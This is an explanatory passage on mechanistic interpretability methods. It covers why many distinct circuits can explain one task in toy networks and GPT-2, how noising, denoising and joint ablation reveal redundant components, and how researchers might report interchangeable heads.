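Searches like these sample a few circuits from a space too large to list. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every candidate. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran each possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

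Méloux and colleagues count working circuits whether or not they are minimal. Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and they count both. The 85 circuits, like the faithful circuits of the six-node network, probably include many that contain others.

The toy model's circuits {A, H1} and {A, H2} run the same algorithm in different heads, but the researchers' next step showed that the algorithm itself can be ambiguous. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found 536 interpretations on average. XOR of x and y can be computed as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x". In a separate test, they swapped internal values between inputs and found that both algorithms matched the network perfectly.

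The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, and the effect was significant up to four gates. A network with more to do has less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also have far more to do, so the toy results don't predict which effect would be stronger in them.

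Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which have only a handful of neurons, they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each remains valid with all the earlier layers added, so the whole network has at least that many. Again, nobody has shown that they are minimal.

### The model or the criteria

These results may mean that neural networks contain many real circuits for each task. They may also mean that the criteria for a circuit are too weak, or that heads and edges are the wrong units. Méloux and colleagues discuss both possibilities. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different things and make the same predictions, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

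In the toy model, both readings are partly right. Either H1 or H2 is enough, which is a fact about the model, but there are two circuits only because the search is for the smallest faithful one. If the circuit must also be complete, only {A, H1, H2} qualifies, and in the example with five jobs, only the set of all ten heads does. In the example with ten equal heads, however, the different circuits come entirely from the tolerance. With a limit of 0.3 on the total loss, no head can be removed, so there is only one circuit.

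The experiments suggest that weak criteria account for a good part of the variety in GPT-2 as well. Chen and colleagues trained masks either to match the model's whole output distribution or, more loosely, only to favor the right answer. For IOI, the two least similar circuits shared 34% of their edges under the stricter goal and 6.4% under the looser one. For the docstring task, the figures were 34% and 11%. Even under the stricter goal, the least similar circuits differed in about two-thirds of their edges.

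Some searches can also assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights inside each layer of a trained network, which destroys its ability to do the induction task, then searched the shuffled network for a circuit that matched the original's behaviour. All the methods did worse than on the trained network. But gradient ranking and mask training still made progress when they set deleted edges to zero (zero ablation), which suggested to Conmy and colleagues that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Chen and colleagues found their low-overlap circuits by mask training with zero ablation, so a shuffled network would be a useful control for them.

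It is harder to tell whether the components are too coarse or too fine. The two low-overlap IOI circuits share 4.1% of their edges and 64.2% of their nodes. The node overlap is only weak evidence that they use the same parts with different wiring, because each circuit uses about 70% of all nodes, and two random selections of the same sizes would share about 54%. The choice of unit also affects whether a circuit seems to work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares keeping only the selected edges with keeping every edge that leaves a selected node. Keeping every such edge raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so this method can make a circuit look faithful when its listed edges can't do the task.

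If H1 and H2 in the toy model were treated as a single component, "the heads that write the mark", the model would again have one minimal circuit, because both heads write the same thing. Grouping components would not help with the XOR network, where two different algorithms fit the same neurons equally well.

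## Testing groups of components and reporting redundancy

A researcher must notice that both H1 and H2 matter before treating them as one component. Ablating either one in the intact model has no effect, and neither does ablating a head that plays no part in the task. Running the test in the opposite direction or removing several components at once can distinguish these cases.

### Corrupting one input and restoring one input

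Researchers also call resample ablation "noising" because it corrupts one component's output in a run on a task sentence (the clean run). Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted sentence and inserts one component's clean output.

Suppose X and Y both feed a later head, and F is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How X and Y combine | F after corrupting X in the clean run | F after restoring X in the corrupted run | Test that detects X |
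|---|---|---|---|
| AND: the later head needs both | 0 | 0 | noising |
| OR: either one is enough | 4 | 4 | denoising |
| Additive: each supplies 2 | 2 | 2 | both |
| X is irrelevant and Y does the work | 4 | 0 | neither |

The AND and OR rows follow Heimersheim and Nanda. H1 and H2 are an OR arrangement, so denoising distinguishes them from an idle head.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues use this difference to sort edges. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the two sets of edges. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to what they call an ADDER gate if both find it.

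To check the labels, they removed one or two edges that enter the same component and used KL divergence to measure how much effect on the output remained. The remaining effect is 0 by definition when both edges are removed.

| Label | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

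These numbers fit the labels closely. They are also a reasonable test of the rule, because the rule doesn't use the effect of removing two edges together.

### What the two directions add in GPT-2

Chen, Zhu and colleagues add denoising to three search methods: ACDC, the gradient method EAP, and Edge Pruning, which trains a mask over the edges. In ACDC, they add the damage from corrupting an edge in the clean run to the change from restoring it in the corrupted run, and compare the sum with the threshold. In EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. In Edge Pruning, they train one mask in each direction and average the two, because the two goals can interfere when trained together. Adding denoising at most doubles the computation.

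They tested GPT-2 small on IOI, on the Greater-Than task and on agreement between a subject and a word like "themselves", with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. If a circuit contains all the redundant routes, deleting it should leave the model with no other way to do the task. The next table gives the model's IOI accuracy after they deleted a 1,000-edge circuit, so lower is better.

| Search method | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
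|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising, but denoising searches poorly on its own. It misses parts of AND gates, and the circuits it finds do the task less well in isolation. Combining noising and denoising produced circuits about as faithful as those from noising alone for ACDC and Edge Pruning, and more faithful ones for EAP. EAP gains most because, under noising, it gives every edge in an OR gate a gradient score near zero, whereas ACDC keeps one edge from each OR gate.

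Using both directions also made the searches more repeatable. Across 30 random seeds, pairs of 1,000-edge IOI circuits from Edge Pruning differed in about 90 fewer edges on average than with noising alone. The reduction was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tabulate only the reductions, so it is unclear how much variation remained.

They then matched the components in ACDC's IOI circuit to Wang and colleagues' classes. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role. For example, several Induction heads fed one S-Inhibition head, and several S-Inhibition heads fed one Backup Name Mover. AND gates joined heads with different roles, such as a Duplicate Token head and a Previous Token head that an Induction head needs together. The three Name Movers fed the output through an ADDER gate. This interpretation covers one method's circuit on one task, but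 it is consistent with the idea that heads in the same class can stand in for one another.

### Where both directions fail

If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it includes additive edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the sorting rule mislabels them as AND edges. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. They also acknowledge that the rule can't identify other kinds of gate, such as XOR.

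Nested gates make redundant components even harder to tell from irrelevant ones. If the output also needs a separate contribution from another head, restoring H1 alone isn't enough, so H1 fails both tests, just as an irrelevant head does.

Both tests can also miss a silent backup. If H2 writes its mark only when H1's is missing, its output in the clean run is 0, so corrupting H2 does nothing, and neither does inserting that 0 into the corrupted run. Denoising detects H1 but not H2. A component that either test detects has some effect, but one that neither detects may still be redundant.

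### Removing two at a time

Ablating H1 and H2 together reveals their contribution in all of these cases. The joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects was 4 for H1 and H2 and 0 for additive heads. For an AND pair it is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, because removing either head alone already causes the full effect.

This difference is usually called an *interaction*, and its sign is easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two internal features from the same biological pathway together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but if each feature could stand in for the others, the ratio would be above 1. The features may well overlap, so that removing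 one already removes part of what another carries, which is different from the substitution that hides H1 and H2.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the comparison to a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. Its circuit has six heads, few enough to ablate all 15 pairs. Ablating a first-layer head together with a head from a separate group had a nearly additive effect, which suggests that those groups have different functions.

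### Blocking sets and minimal circuits

In the toy model, the minimal blocking sets (sets of components whose joint removal destroys the behaviour) are {A} and {H1, H2}. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, since otherwise it would have to produce the behaviour with the whole set removed. The circuits {A, H1} and {A, H2} meet this condition, and neither would if it lost a component.

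Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove a general version in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. They show that

- the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and
- the smallest hitting set for all the faithful circuits is a smallest blocking set.

In the toy model, {A, H1} hits both blocking sets, and {A} hits both circuits.

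Their definition of a blocking set requires that no circuit in the network stays faithful after losing the set. This is stricter than requiring that removing the set breaks the full model. The two definitions coincide if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. The duality depends on this condition.

Otherwise, the duality can give the wrong size for the smallest circuit, as it does in the six-node XOR network. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the full network's output, so each looks like a blocking set of size one, and the smallest set that hits all five is {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. The duality would therefore give a smallest circuit of five nodes, but {v₁} is faithful by itself, so the smallest circuit has one node. The usual faithfulness test for the IOI circuit has the same problem because of the Negative Name Movers.

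When the condition holds, researchers can work up from small blocking sets. In the toy model:

1. Remove each head alone. Only A breaks the model, so {A} is a blocking set, and every circuit needs at least one head. The set {A} by itself scores 0, so the search continues.
2. Remove pairs that don't contain A. The only one is {H1, H2}, and it breaks the model.
3. Find the smallest set that hits both. It has two heads, for example {A, H1}, and it scores 4.

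Every faithful circuit must include at least one head from each of these two blocking sets, so one head is not enough and the minimum is two. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size. Hadad, Katz and Bassan calculated their lower bound for the digits network this way.

Blocking sets also distinguish irrelevant components from redundant ones. A component is irrelevant if no minimal blocking set contains it, and redundant if it appears in minimal blocking sets but only in ones with other members. Under monotonicity, a component is in some minimal blocking set exactly when it is in some subset-minimal circuit. If v is in a subset-minimal circuit C, removing v and everything outside C breaks the behaviour, so these removals form a blocking set. Any minimal blocking set inside it must include v, because otherwise all the removals would lie outside C and leave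 C working. The converse follows in the same way.

A list of minimal blocking sets can be much shorter than a list of minimal circuits. In the example with five jobs and two interchangeable heads for each, there are 32 minimal circuits but only five minimal blocking sets, one pair per job. Listing blocking sets saves little when heads contribute additively. If ten heads contribute equally to the score and any five can be removed, there are 252 minimal circuits and 210 minimal blocking sets.

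The size of the smallest blocking set is a measure of redundancy. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that the smallest group of heads whose joint ablation destroys a capability grows from one or two heads in small models and early in training to three in large models and late in training. The paper recommends studying a circuit soon after it forms, before copies of it spread.

### What it costs to test every group

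In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. The next table gives the number of pairs and triples of edges, and the time to test them at one second each.

| Components | Pairs | Time | Triples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 2.9 hours | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
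| 10,000 edges | 50 million | 1.6 years | 167 billion | 5,300 years |
| 32,491 edges | 528 million | 17 years | 5.7 trillion | 180,000 years |
| 386,713 edges | 75 billion | 2,400 years | 9.6 quadrillion | 305 million years |

Researchers can test every pair of heads but not every pair of edges, so they need to choose which groups of edges to try. Denoising can narrow the choice. If it flags 200 edges that noising missed, there are only 19,900 pairs to test. Greedy search also takes little compute, but it can't detect exactly redundant components when each shows no effect on its own.

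Another option is to remove a group that one already knows about and see which other components become important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each candidate by

growth = (size of its ablation effect with the known group removed) − (size of its ablation effect in the intact model).

With H1 as the known group, H2 has a growth of 4 − 0 = 4, and an irrelevant head has 0 − 0 = 0. An important head also gets 0 if it works the same way in both conditions, so a high score identifies heads that gain importance. Gong and colleagues measure the change across the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so they don't need to know the right answer.

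When a group of components is removed, the change in a candidate's effect provably equals the sum of all interactions between the candidate and that group, including interactions among three or more components. If H1, H2 and H3 can each do the job alone, removing any two of them has no effect, because the third still does the job. Removing H3 has an effect only if H1 and H2 have both been removed first. The method therefore depends on starting from a group that includes all the other substitutes.

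For IOI, they started from the three Name Movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. This takes 284 evaluations, while testing all pairs takes 10,296. A Backup Name Mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based only on the intact model. Starting instead from groups of three other heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave about 40%, no better than chance. Wang and colleagues also found these backups by removing the Name Movers, so a method that repeats that step has an advantage. Two other results don't depend on their list of backups. Holding the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers sharply lowered the model's score, and adding those heads to a circuit without backups cut its completeness gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

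A simpler method is to sort heads by what they do and ablate each class as a unit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removes the five heads in each model that act most like induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. This destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' gain from repetition, so the five heads were not a blocking set in any model. For larger groups, it can be hard to find a separate comparison group. In Pythia-2.8B, the group of related heads has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and any comparison group from the same layers must overlap it. The one available shared 222 of those heads, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of the gain.

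One can also ablate an entire circuit and search the rest of the model for a second one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* does this in four models and finds almost nothing, but it cautions that a backup might only appear with a different search goal, different data or many more edges. The search can detect only alternatives that share no essential component with the first circuit. In the toy model it would miss H2, because removing the circuit {A, H1} leaves no component that reads H2's mark.

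### One circuit, all of them, or a core with alternatives

Researchers who find interchangeable components still have to decide how to report them. If a circuit needs A and either H1 or H2, they could report one minimal circuit, such as {A, H1}, or the union of all minimal circuits, {A, H1, H2}. They could also report the common core, A, and the group {H1, H2}, noting that the circuit needs at least one member of the group.

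Most search methods produce a single minimal circuit, which is the shortest working explanation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues point out that a faithful circuit with as few edges as possible keeps only one edge from each OR gate. Such a circuit is a good explanation of how the model could do the task. But the search may keep one edge rather than another by chance, and a reader may conclude that the other edges do nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that calling the result "the" circuit leads researchers to overlook other, equally valid circuits.

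The 13-head IOI circuit leaves out all eight Backup Name Movers with a gap of only 0.1. A search that visited the heads in another order might instead keep a backup and drop a Name Mover. Anyone reporting that circuit would then credit the task to a head that contributes little in the intact model.

Completeness requires the union, which is also the safer choice for someone who plans to intervene on the model. Disabling {A, H1} removes a behaviour because A is gone, but someone who disables only H1 needs to know about H2. Gong and colleagues likewise argue that explanations must cover the parts that take over when the main ones fail. However, the union mixes components that normally produce the behaviour with ones that could but normally don't, and it grows quickly when searches disagree, as they did in Chen, Jin and colleagues' zero-ablation runs. If some components oppose each other, the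 union may not be faithful. For IOI, it would list the backups and the Name Movers as equal members. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit comes close to this, and only its class names show that eight heads are usually in reserve.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search repeatedly and keeping the edges that most runs select. In its larger models, those edges recovered nearly all of the circuits' performance. In other cases a core can be useless alone. The toy model's core is {A}, which scores 0, and the five-job example's core is empty. Majority voting can also hide an alternative. If every run visits H1 before H2, every run deletes H1, and H2 looks like part of the core.

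Adding the interchangeable groups to the report solves the first problem. The description "A and at least one of H1 and H2" is barely longer than either circuit, and it gives both minimal circuits and both blocking sets. Reporting groups requires more testing, because researchers must show that the members of each group can replace each other and record which of them are active in the intact run.

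The IOI heads would be awkward to report as a redundant group. The natural group has eleven members, the three Name Movers that normally copy the name and their eight backups, but four of the backups don't reliably copy the right name. In Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, removing nine of the eleven one after another lowered F from 2.62 to 0.81, mostly in steps of 0.1 to 0.4. If the group worked like an OR gate, F would have stayed constant until the last head was removed. The heads share the work to some extent as well as substituting for one another, so "at least one of eleven" would overstate how interchangeable they are. Giving the score after each removal would describe the group more accurately.
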